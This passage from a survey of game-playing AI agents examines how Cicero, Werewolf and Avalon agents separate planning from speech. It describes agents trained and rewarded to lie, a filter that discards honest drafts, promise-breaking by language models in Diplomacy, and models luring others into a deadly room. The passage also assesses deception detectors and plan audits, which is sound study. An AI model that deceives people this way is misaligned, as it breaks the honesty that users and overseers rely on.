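When opponents plan, a change in the truthfulness of an agent's messages is unlikely to affect its score noticeably, because talking more barely changes the score. Against six Ciceros, the talkative version gained only 1.4 percentage points, about as much as chance alone could produce. Communication still had some value in these games, since a version that neither sent messages nor used incoming ones in its planning scored only 10.5%. But that version lacked both abilities, so its score does not show how much sending messages alone was worth.

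Neither group of opponents responds to a false promise as a person would, so these scores cannot show whether honesty is an advantage. Finding out would require games in which different versions of Cicero played against people. Bakhtin and colleagues considered extensive testing with people impractical, and their league games used only the complete program.

### Coordination with people

The league games are more direct evidence of whether people and Cicero acted on each other's messages. Bakhtin and colleagues counted both coordinated supports, in which the supported move took place, and effective supports, which changed the result of a turn.

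| Orders | Coordinated support moves per game | Effective supports per game |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, which ignores all messages | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Cicero before the turn's conversations | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Cicero's final orders | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| People | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The first two rows compare orders that never took effect with what the other players did. This probably exaggerates the benefit of talk, because those players had often talked with Cicero before choosing their moves. If Italy agreed to a new plan with Cicero, Cicero's earlier orders would fit Italy's final ones less well.

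The counts also combine two kinds of trust. Cicero may have supported a move because it relied on Italy's message, or Italy may have moved because it relied on Cicero's promise of support. The increase from 2.1 to 2.6 therefore does not show whose messages caused it. In the later games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people who knew they were facing an AI followed its suggestions about half as often as they followed one another's.

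### Talk between language models without a planner

Cheap talk can also change the behaviour of language models that have no separate planner. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in ten-round games between two copies of the same model. In each round, both players chose action A or B. Two of the four games were the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the table above. In the third, Harmony, A was the better choice whatever the other player did. In the fourth, Snowdrift, a player did better by choosing the opposite of its partner's action.

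In half the games, each player first wrote one sentence to the other, and both saw the messages before choosing. The researchers presented each game in six ways, such as a business decision or a matter of international relations. They ran 100 pairs for every combination, for a total of 19,200 games.

Players switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, and increased it in five.

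Qwen and Granite account for most of the average reduction. Without messages, they switched more than 90% of the time, even in Harmony, where switching away from A could only lower their scores. Messages reduced their switching rates by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Much of the benefit therefore came from suppressing these two models' strange habit of alternating.

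Contrary to the theory of credible promises, messages also reduced switching more in the Prisoner's Dilemma (46 percentage points), where a promise to cooperate is not credible in a single round, than in the Stag Hunt (39 points), where it is. Repeated play gives players more reason to cooperate, which may explain part of this. When Lorè and colleagues replayed the games with different final messages, even unrelated text reduced Qwen's expected switching by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a real message from the partner. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real message.

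Behaviour can become more stable without becoming more honest. For example, a player that promised A in every round and always chose B would have a switching rate of zero. In these experiments, cooperation became more common and average payoffs rose in all four games, but the researchers did not measure whether each message matched the action that followed. The same network wrote the messages and chose the actions, without a separate plan. These models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

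### Advice to a player with the same goal

If conflicting interests were the only obstacle to belief, people should readily accept messages from a program that is trying to help them win. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this by turning Cicero into an adviser called PHOLUS. PHOLUS showed players the moves Cicero would make and the messages it would send in their position, and updated this advice whenever they sent a message.

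The researchers ran 12 games of Diplomacy with 41 players, some of them veterans and others novices who had never played and did not know the rules. Each turn, the program randomly gave each player advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither.

| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

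Even novices rejected two thirds of the move advice from a program much better at the game than they were. But this rate understates the program's influence, because players often reworded a suggestion or took only part of it. For example, PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" and the player sent the same question as a full sentence.

The researchers estimated the value of the advice by relating each player's gain or loss of supply centres in a turn to the kind of advice, the player's experience, the country and the stage of the game. Players gained most with advice on both moves and messages, and slightly less with advice on moves alone. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about a twentieth of a centre per turn. Advice on messages alone was also associated with worse results, perhaps because Cicero's messages are less useful to a player who isn't following its moves.

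Novices seemed to benefit most. In five games with both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four the novices finished with more centres than they started with. The games were few and the estimated effects are small, so the evidence that advice helped is only suggestive.

An adviser that shares its user's interests can still recommend misleading a player who doesn't share them. In one exchange, a player controlling Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked about the unexpected attack. PHOLUS, which shared Italy's interest in keeping Warsaw, suggested replies that feigned ignorance, including "I thought you were lying". The player ignored the suggestions, asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and held the city.

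PHOLUS's advice did not always match its user's aims either. When a player wanted an alliance, PHOLUS sometimes recommended moves that the prospective ally would consider hostile. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served Cicero's goals more than the player's, and consider it less useful to players willing to give up some immediate gain for a partnership. Such players have good reason to discount the advice, even if PHOLUS accurately reports the move Cicero would make.

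## Separation: how later agents divide planning from speaking

Later agents keep Cicero's separate planner but change what it passes to the dialogue model. Some planners pass a tone of voice, an estimate of who is on which side, or an instruction to make a particular claim. Others choose among messages that the dialogue model has already written. In Cicero, a message that matches the plan is sincere, but in some of these later agents the plan itself can be to lie, so a message that matches it can be dishonest.

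### Why a list of moves is not enough in Werewolf

Many of these agents play Werewolf, a game about hidden identities. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a nine-player version. Three players are werewolves, who know one another, and the other six form the Good side, with three villagers and three special roles (a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter). Each night, the werewolves choose someone to kill, and the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. Each day, the players speak in turn and then vote to remove someone. The Good side wins by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves win by eliminating either all the villagers or all three special roles.

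Moves in this game are mostly votes and night-time choices, while the talk is mostly about who the players are. Wu and colleagues tested whether planned moves could still guide speech, as they do in Cicero. They trained a language model to predict players' next actions from the speeches and the state of the game. In 100 test games, the model was right at most 37% of the time on any day, and about 43% to 45% of the time for votes. Early speakers often name several suspects and make up their minds after hearing the others.

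The researchers also built a version of their agent whose planner and language model exchanged only one planned action per speaker. It won 34.4% of its games, compared with 53.5% for the full agent. A single action is much cruder than one of Cicero's intents, so this result supports the claim that Werewolf needs richer instructions more strongly than the claim that Cicero's design is weak.

### Instructions about what to claim

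The full agent has three parts. A language model called the Listener summarises each speech and converts it into a table with a row for each player. The table records, for example, that the speaker called Player 7 a werewolf, but not whether the claim is true. The planner, called the Thinker, is a separate neural network that reads these tables and chooses the agent's moves. It also fills in a table of the same kind, which serves as the instruction for the agent's next speech. The dialogue model, called the Presenter, turns the instruction into sentences.

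Wu and colleagues trained the Thinker on data from 18,800 recorded human games and through self-play. The self-play games did not need a language model, because one Thinker's instruction could serve directly as the others' input. Unlike Cicero's self-play, which had no messages, these games allowed the planner to learn which statements lead to better results.

A message filter compares each speech with its instruction. The Listener converts the speech back into a table, and anything the speaker claims about itself must match the instruction exactly. Claims about other players must agree with the instruction where it covers them. The filter allows invented claims about matters the instruction does not cover, so the planner again controls only part of what the agent says. If no draft passes within a set number of attempts, the program produces a speech from fixed rules.

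Adding the Thinker raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 36.7% to 47.4% in one set of about 600 games, and GPT-4's from 37.9% to 41.1% in another. In 200 further games, each with one person and eight agents, the people won 40.5% of the time and the two types of agent won 46.9% and 45.3%, but only 13 people took part.

### Tones and styles chosen by a solver

A planner can also choose only the manner of a message and leave its content to the language model. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), Gemp, Patel and colleagues represent a conversation as a game tree. On each turn, a player picks from a short list of instructions, such as to write in an assertive or submissive tone. The language model could follow the instruction in many ways, so the tree treats its message as a chance event. When the conversation ends, another language model estimates each player's payoff.

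An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization then solves the game. It repeatedly calculates how much each player would have gained from a different instruction at each point and shifts probability toward the instructions that would have done better. Eventually, neither player can gain much by changing strategy.

Gemp and colleagues tried this in three settings. The solver chooses a tone when trading fruit, a day to propose when scheduling a meeting, and an appeal to logic, character or emotion when debating.

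| Setting | Gain from following the solver | Gain still available from switching again |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The debate payoff is either 0 or 1, so a gain of 0.106 is substantial. But a language model judged the debates, and people might have judged them differently.

The messages followed their instructions only loosely. Another model correctly identified the instruction behind 75 of 100 debate messages, compared with about 33 expected from guessing. This test evaluated the language model but did not filter out the messages that failed.

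A tone can mislead even though it is neither true nor false. In fruit trading, the solver at first favoured the submissive tone, which Gemp and colleagues suggest may exploit the other language model's sense of responsibility or fairness. The solver selected this tone because it raised the player's payoff, not because the player was willing to give way. The language model supplies any facts in the message, such as which days a player is free, and the solver does not control whether they are true. The main experiments measured payoffs and agreement with instructions, but not honesty.

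### Choosing among finished messages

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) reversed the order of the work. Their language model writes three possible statements, then the planner chooses one. The game has seven players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor who can protect one player each night, and three villagers.

The language model first guesses each player's role and rates how far to trust them. It then writes candidate statements one at a time, along with its private reasoning for each, and is instructed to make every new statement strategically different from the earlier ones. The planner, a small neural network, converts the statements and their reasoning into vectors and compares them with a vector for the current situation. The closer the match, the more likely the planner is to choose that statement.

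In one example, the agent is a werewolf and thinks Player 1 is probably the Seer. The three candidates cover most of the range from withholding information to lying.

| What the werewolf could say | Private reasoning | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| It is the Seer and has seen that Player 1 is a werewolf | Get the probable Seer voted out | Lie |
| The group should consider whether Player 2 or Player 3 is a werewolf | Create confusion and mistrust | Misleading suggestion |
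| It would rather listen to the others for now | Let the others suspect one another | Withholding |

Cicero's value-based filter also ranks finished messages, but all of them are written from its real plan. Xu and colleagues' planner can choose a lie every time if lying wins more games. Its training reward doesn't depend on whether statements are true. The planner receives 100 points for a win and −100 for a loss, with a few points for events such as a successful killing or a correct vote.

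Choosing statements this way seems to help werewolves more than villagers. When Xu and colleagues let the language model write a single statement and used the planner only for votes and night-time moves, the werewolves' win rate fell from 70% to 66% and the villagers' from 30% to 28%. Both differences are within the margin of error. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that werewolves benefit more because they have to invent something convincing, while villagers can simply be honest.

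The planner reads ordinary text, so it can work with other language models. After being trained with GPT-3.5, it raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35% without further training. In games with six people, the complete agent won 52% of the time, the same as a person in its place. The people knew which player was the agent, and the consent form had warned them that it might lie.

When the agent played a werewolf, its private reasoning sometimes slipped into its public statement and revealed its role. Its lies could also be inconsistent, as when it claimed to be the Doctor on the first day and then said on the second that it had learned nothing during the night. Xu and colleagues say that having several candidates reduces both problems, because the planner can choose a better one.

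A planner built for comparison chose from 13 preset speech acts, such as claiming to be the Seer or targeting a particular player. It won 27% of its games against the main agent, while a copy of the main agent won 30%. The list had no act for defending an accused teammate, which a werewolf often needs to do.

*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), from several of the same researchers, combines the two approaches. The program collects statements from 1,000 games and sorts them into clusters, initially three for werewolves and two for each of the other roles. A planner learns which cluster to choose from, and the researchers then fine-tune the language model on preferences between candidate statements. This makes the separation less complete because some of the strategy moves into the language model.

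### Beliefs about who is on which side

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) presents GRAIL, an agent built for Avalon, another game of hidden roles. In the paper's version, four Good players try to find two Evil ones. Players propose a party for each quest and vote on it. The members of an approved party secretly decide whether the quest succeeds. Good wins after three successes and Evil after three failures.

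A small example shows why the researchers moved this reasoning out of the language model. Suppose two of five players are Evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one of the two Evil players, so Eve, the fifth player, must be Good. Some smaller language models trained for reasoning got this wrong.

GRAIL stores its beliefs in a factor graph, a network that links uncertain quantities to the rules and evidence that constrain them. One rule is that exactly two players are Evil. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 human games estimates how strongly each vote and quest result suggests that a particular player is Evil. The language model reads the discussion and outputs only whether suspicion of a player should be higher, lower or unchanged. The program converts this output into a starting probability that the player is Evil of 0.5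 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, respectively. β is near zero early in the game, when there is little evidence, and increases later.

The program combines all this into a belief about each player. GRAIL approves a party only if every member is more likely Good than Evil, and the language model uses the same beliefs to write messages. Against four kinds of Evil team, GRAIL won 75% of games, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model working without a separate program. Each pairing played only 20 games, so this gap means little. The advantage was clearer with small models. With the factor graph alone, the win rate stayed at about 75% even when the language model had only 8 billion parameters.

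Three copies of GRAIL then joined one person against two human Evil players, who did not know that any player was a program. Good won about ten of these 15 games (67%), and about four of 15 (27%) when OpenAI's o4-mini took GRAIL's place. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

Rahimirad and colleagues measured how often messages misdescribed the game, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. GRAIL's messages did so less often than the comparison agent's at every model size. This measure is closer to a test of honesty than a win rate is, but it compares messages with the state of the game, not with GRAIL's beliefs about the players.

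GRAIL also had little reason to lie, because it played only on the Good side. The researchers left out special roles to study detecting deception rather than producing it. They say that an Evil version would need to model what other players believe about it. Passing beliefs to the dialogue model worked well in a role where sharing true beliefs usually helps. An Evil player already knows who is Evil, and would lose the game if its dialogue model reported this.

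### Separate strategies for moving and speaking

*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to improve an Avalon agent's strategy before play. For moves, the model writes a short program that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position, and a tree search uses those estimates to look several moves ahead. For speech, the model writes a worksheet of questions for the agent to answer before it talks. The answers include which players it suspects and a subtle statement that casts doubt on them without accusing them directly.

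The program tests both strategies in self-play, prompts the language model to improve each one separately, and then combines them. The worksheet can make speech more strategic, but optimising the strategies separately does not directly reward agreement between them.

In 30 games, ten people each played with five copies of the agent. The agents won 33% of the time and the people 37%, a difference well within the margin of error. The agents scored higher than the people on concealment but lower on reasoning and cooperation. But the participants rated the agents, while an experimenter rated the people, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare.

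The agents concealed their roles partly by voting in much the same way whatever their role. People's votes differed noticeably by role, which helped others work out who they were. Consistent voting helps even Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil but must hide that knowledge because Evil can still win by identifying Merlin. The agent can therefore hide its role without saying anything that an observer could check.

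### Planning in text within one model

Other agents have no separate planner. Their language model writes out its reasoning and then uses it to choose a move or write a message. According to Gemp and colleagues, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman's *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) automatically builds worked examples that show a language model how to solve games. ReCon, an Avalon agent, plans from its own point of view and then revises the plan by considering how the other players would see it.

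Light and colleagues' agent won 61% of its games against an adapted version of ReCon. Both agents used about the same amount of text per round, so the result was not due to longer reasoning. But the researchers compared only wins, so their result doesn't show whether ReCon's statements were more or less honest.

Written reasoning doesn't necessarily control what a model does. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors and then play 100 separate games. It correctly concluded every time that it should choose at random, but it still played rock too often. In a design like Cicero's, the agent plays whatever move the planner chooses, so this gap between reasoning and action cannot arise.

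Two agents from 2026 continue this approach. In *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a Werewolf agent writes thoughts of at most 25 words to guide its next remark. Its prompt permits "deception or strategic misdirection" when this suits the agent's role. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes training for Werewolf and Avalon in which a single model writes a response and the program extracts a move from it. It tests reading other players separately from influencing them. The influence tests measure whether messages change votes or team approvals, so a lie would score as well as an equally effective true statement.

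### What each design checks

Win rates from these studies are not directly comparable. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that results depend on the model, but also on who may speak, what history players can see and how speech relates to legal moves. The designs are easier to compare by what they control and check.

| Agent | Game | What the planner controls | What checks the message | Whether the researchers measured honesty |
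|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Diplomacy | Orders for sender and recipient | Filters for the plan, nonsense and expected score | Partly: agreement with the plan, in samples |
| Wu and colleagues | Werewolf | Claims about roles and actions | A filter for agreement with the instruction | No: wins and quality of speech |
| Gemp and colleagues | Bargaining, scheduling and debate | Tone, proposed day or style of argument | A separate model, in tests only | No: payoffs and agreement with instructions |
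| Xu and colleagues | Werewolf | The choice among three statements | Only the planner's own choice | No: wins |
| Rahimirad and colleagues | Avalon, Good side only | Beliefs about roles, and moves | A judge model, in tests only | Partly: false statements about the game |
| Light and colleagues | Avalon | Moves, with a separate worksheet for speech | The main account describes no filter | No: wins and ratings of concealment |

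### When the planner orders a lie

In Werewolf and Avalon, one side must hide its identity to win. A planner that controls what an agent on that side claims will therefore learn to choose lies, and a good dialogue model will put them into words.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which Players 3, 6 and 7 are werewolves. Player 8 has claimed to be the Seer and accused Player 7. An agent built to their design is playing Player 3, whose turn it is to speak.

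The Listener records Player 8's claim and accusation. The Thinker knows that Player 7 is a werewolf, so it has good reason to think that Player 8 is the Seer. It instructs the Presenter to claim that Player 3 is the Seer, has checked Player 9 and found them good, and suspects Player 8 of being a werewolf. The villagers then have two supposed Seers to choose between. Player 3 never checked Player 9, but Player 9 really is good, which may make the speech more convincing.

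The filter now compares the Presenter's draft with the instruction. The drafts below are invented.

| Draft speech by Player 3 | Honest? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm the Seer. I checked Player 9, who is good. I suspect Player 8." | No | Passes |
| "I'm only a villager, but I suspect Player 8." | No | Discarded |
| "Player 8 is right. Player 7 and I are werewolves." | Yes | Discarded |

The second and third drafts both fail because what Player 3 says about itself does not match the instruction. The filter that keeps the speech coherent with the plan also blocks the only honest draft.

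This is a clearer case of lying than any of the disputed examples from Cicero. The Thinker also predicts every player's identity, an output Wu and colleagues added to reveal what it has deduced. If it predicts that Player 8 is the Seer while instructing the Presenter to call Player 8 a werewolf, the agent's speech contradicts its own recorded prediction.

The training also directly rewards a werewolf for creating false beliefs. The werewolf earns points when the Good players' predictions of its identity move toward a Good role. If that role is the Seer, the reward is four times the change in probability, added up over the Good players. Suppose a speech persuades five of them to shift 20 percentage points each from "Player 3 is a werewolf" to "Player 3 is the Seer". The total change is 1, so the werewolf earns 4 points, the same as for winning the game. No part of Cicero had a comparable reward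 for deceiving people.

The same training encourages honesty in other roles. The Seer earns 2 points for accurately reporting the previous night's check, and the Witch earns 1 for accurately reporting the use of a potion. Any player, including a werewolf, earns 1 point for announcing a vote and then casting it. A werewolf can therefore learn to vote as it announced while lying about its role.

The werewolves' boldest lie, claiming to be the Seer, depended partly on imitating people. When Wu and colleagues reduced the weight on human examples to zero late in training, the werewolves stopped making this claim, which is hard to make convincingly. Posing as a villager was easier to learn. The researchers kept a small weight on the human examples so that the werewolves would continue to claim to be the Seer.

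The Thinker's instructions also made GPT-4 better at hiding that it was a werewolf. Ten experienced players checked speeches for obvious errors, which included contradicting the rules and admitting to being a werewolf. As a werewolf, GPT-4 avoided such errors in 67% of speeches on its own and in 96% with the Thinker's instructions. GPT-3.5 improved only from 25% to 29%, because it often revealed its role even when told not to. These speeches had not gone through the filter, so the improvement came from the instructions alone.

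People were still harder to fool than other agents. With the Thinker and GPT-4, werewolves won 78% to 80% of games among agents but 65% of games that included a person. Even when the werewolves' speeches were consistent, players often became suspicious because the werewolves acted as a group, for example by all voting for the same player.

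## Checkability: comparing statements with plans, with and without a separate planner

When Wu and colleagues' Werewolf agent falsely accuses a player, anyone who can read its planner's predictions can show that it was lying. Nobody can do this with a human werewolf, who leaves no record of their predictions.

Checkability is the best argument that a separate planner makes an agent more trustworthy. The planner's choice is an explicit record, so an auditor can compare messages with it instead of guessing what the agent meant. The comparison works only if the record determines what the agent does, is up to date when the agent sends the message, covers the subject of the message, and can be read by somebody other than the opponent.

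### Auditing Cicero

Cicero's planned orders do determine its moves, whatever the dialogue model has written, so an auditor has no other decision to look for.

Knowing which orders to compare with a message is harder, because Cicero keeps revising its orders and, in the league, could send a message based on orders it had just replaced. An auditor would need to know which orders the dialogue model received, which were current when Cicero sent the message, and which Cicero finally submitted. The table applies this to Austria's promise of support from Serbia.

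| Orders the dialogue model received | Orders in force when Austria sent the promise | Final orders | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Support | Support | Sincere and kept |
| Support | Support | No support | Sincere but later broken |
| Support | No support | No support | Out of date when sent |
| No support | No support | No support | Contradicted the plan from the start |

Existing records are much less complete. Wongkamjan and colleagues saved intents for only a fraction of the messages in their 2024 study of Cicero's games with people.

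Access is also a problem. Opponents have the best reason to check the record, but Austria could never surprise Italy if Italy could read Austria's orders during play. A referee could read them instead, or the program's operator could publish them after the game. To prove that it had not altered the plans, the operator could publish a short code, computed from the plan and a secret random number, as the planner produced each one. After the game, it would release the plans and the random numbers so that anyone could recompute the codes and compare them with the published ones. For the league games, Meta's public data appear not to include the intents.

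The last difficulty is that orders cover only part of what players talk about. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used keywords to sort 842 messages that human Diplomacy players had labelled as lies. Only 286 of them, about a third, contained words about orders, such as "support" or "convoy". In smaller groups of messages, players professed trust, made excuses or claimed not to know something, and 459 messages contained none of the keywords. The method is crude, since the unsorted messages include "I can settle for survival. Deal.", which may well have been about moves. Even so, a record of orders would probably expose only a minority of the lies people tell in Diplomacy.

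A planner that also controls claims, like the Thinker, leaves a more complete record. But its instructions may include a lie, so an auditor would have to compare the speech with the planner's predictions as well as its instructions.

### Judging an offer without seeing the plan

Italy cannot read Austria's orders, but it can work out whether Austria's offer would make a good trap. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues built a detector, CTRL-D, that does this using Cicero's value function. It works in five steps:

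1. A parser translates the message into abstract meaning representation and extracts two sets of orders: those the sender wants from the recipient and those the sender promises to give.
2. Cicero's policy supplies the orders the recipient would otherwise have given. The detector also needs an alternative set of orders for the sender, in case the promise is false.
3. Cicero's value function estimates the expected scores for combinations of these orders.
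4. The detector calculates three differences between the scores, called Bait, Switch and Edge.
5. A small neural network combines the differences with a numerical representation of the message's wording and decides whether the message is a lie.

Let r′ be the orders requested from the recipient and r the recipient's own plan. Let s′ be the orders the sender promises and s the alternative. The recipient's expected score is u_R and the sender's is u_S. The differences are then

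Bait = u_R(r′, s′) − u_R(r, s′)

Switch = u_R(r′, s′) − u_R(r′, s)

Edge = u_S(r′, s) − u_S(r, s)

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender breaks the promise. Edge is what the sender gains from the recipient's acceptance if the sender breaks the promise.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to use its army in Tyrolia to support Austria's move from Vienna to Bohemia. In return, Austria promises that its army in Serbia will support Italy's move into Bulgaria. Italy had planned to keep the army in Tyrolia available to defend Venice. If Austria is lying, it will withhold the support and attack Venice. The scores below are invented.

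| Italy's orders | Austria's orders | Italy's expected score | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Austria asks | As promised | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Italy's own plan | As promised | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| As Austria asks | Attack on Venice | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Italy's own plan | Attack on Venice | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Bait is 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04, so the offer is attractive. Switch is 0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10, so Italy would lose a lot if the offer were false. Edge is 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06, so a treacherous Austria would profit from Italy's help. The network would use these figures as signs of a possible trap and combine them with the offer's wording.

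However, none of the formulas uses Austria's score when both players keep the deal, which is 0.19 here. If that score were 0.26, Austria would do better by keeping its promise than by attacking Venice, yet Bait, Switch and Edge would stay the same. They show that the offer could work as a trap, but not that Austria would want to use it as one. Showing that requires comparing Austria's scores for keeping and breaking the promise once Italy has accepted, which is the test for a self-committing promise. The network can learn how often such offers turn out to be lies only from examples.

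### How well the detector works

The examples came from 12 games between people who had labelled their own lies. The researchers trained the detector on 344 messages with hand-annotated proposals, 59 of them lies, and 1,500 others that the parser had processed. They tested it on 1,000 further messages, including 80 lies.

They compared it with an older neural network from Peskov and colleagues and with Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters. In one version, Llama received the board, the message and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender, and answered whether the sender was being deceptive. In the other, Llama compared the message with each predicted order separately, and the program flagged the message if at least as many orders conflicted with it as agreed. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share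 of lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected proposals | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, one overall judgement | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, order by order | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Older neural network | 26.3% | 17.1% |

About 8% of messages flagged at random would be lies, since 8% of test messages were lies. The precision of Llama's overall judgement was hardly better. It flagged nearly half of all messages, often because the sender proposed something other than the orders Cicero had predicted, although a player usually has several reasonable options.

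CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. With so few flags, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. It also missed 61 of the 80 lies, although Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted high recall so that players would stop and think about suspicious offers. For 41 of the missed lies, the detector had no proposal to evaluate. Correcting the parser's errors in the other 20 let it catch five more.

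The researchers did not test a version of the network that received only the wording, so it is unclear how much Cicero's values contributed. The five extra lies suggest that the values helped, because the corrected proposals affect the network only through them.

CTRL-D's one false alarm shows the weakness in the formulas. Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on England. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word.

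A second test used Meta's much larger collection of games, which has no labels for lies. Reviewers checked the flagged messages by comparing the sender's promises with their final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with 72.7% precision, and Llama's order-by-order method flagged 6.6% with 28.2% precision. Reviewers counted a sincere promise that the sender later dropped as deception, so these precision figures are not comparable with the 95% from the first test.

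The detector needs no access to the sender's program, so players could use it against people and any kind of AI agent. Nobody has yet tested whether its warnings help players during a game.

### Agents in which one model plans and speaks

Many recent agents have no separate planner. A single language model reads a description of the game, writes the messages and chooses the moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets general-purpose models play Diplomacy this way without special training. The model being tested plays France, mostly against copies of a small model.

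To see which promises models keep, the researchers followed four models through eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and sorted them into four types: defence (such as non-aggression pacts), neutrality, joint attacks and support for another player's units. A second copy compared the promises with France's next orders.

| Share of promises broken | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
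|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%) and Kimi the largest (51.2%). Nearly half of Kimi's promises were about joint attacks, which all four models often failed to carry out, but this explains little of the difference. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi would still have broken about 48%.

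Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break those that would restrict them most. Part of this pattern may simply reflect how hard each promise is to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many models ordered their units to hold more than half the time, but keeping a promise of support requires writing one exact order. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the list of possible orders in the prompt left out support for other players' units, so some of the broken promises of support were probably mistakes.

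The way the judges identified promises may also have raised the rates. Their instructions treat phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so a suggestion that the other player rejected could count as a broken promise. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time. All three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so this shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent but not that its judgments are correct. The rates also cannot be compared with those for Cicero, which are shares of all messages rather than of promises.

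Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared how models and people negotiate. They took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and had three models write replies in a player's place. Another model labelled the replies for eight tactics, including reasoning, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. All three models differed from people, though the largest, Magistral, came closest.

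The study does not measure honesty, because the models gave no orders against which their messages could be checked. It counts a justification as reasoning whether or not it is the speaker's real reason. Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender gained supply centres, and this made the models' style more human. Selecting messages this way does not distinguish successful lies from successful honest offers, so the training could make a model sound more human without making it more truthful.

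### Evasion, falsehood and luring

In the game *Among Us*, most players are crewmates who complete tasks around a map, while one or more impostors secretly kill them. Players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games, each with four to eight copies of Llama 3.2.

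Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as vague or evasive, 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment; the rest were unclassified. In one evasive remark, a player says it was near Storage earlier but "didn't really see what happened". The program logs every action, so an auditor could use the log to expose a false alibi. A log or a plan is much less useful for checking evasive remarks, because they contain too few specific claims to contradict it.

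The 2.2% rate of falsehoods is uncertain. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a random sample of 50 statements, but at that rate the sample would contain about one falsehood, too few to show whether Gemini identifies them reliably.

Evasion was more frequent in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger see this as a response to social pressure, though games with more ejections also have more meetings and so more talk of every kind. No type of deception reliably predicted which side won.

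Newer models can deceive more actively. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and the others do not. Claude Opus 5 proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 82%. Grok 4.6 more often stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put somebody in the room (69%). At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of all runs. An auditor can identify this deception without seeing the agent's plan, because the game determines what the informed agent knows. But whether a promise is sincere depends on what the speaker intends to do.

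### Private notes and written reasoning as a plan

A single model may write something like a plan, in private notes or in reasoning before it acts, and a program can save both. Duffy and colleagues' program prompts each model to write a private summary of the negotiations, including the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". This is close to what an auditor would want, but the researchers compared the models' promises only with their orders.

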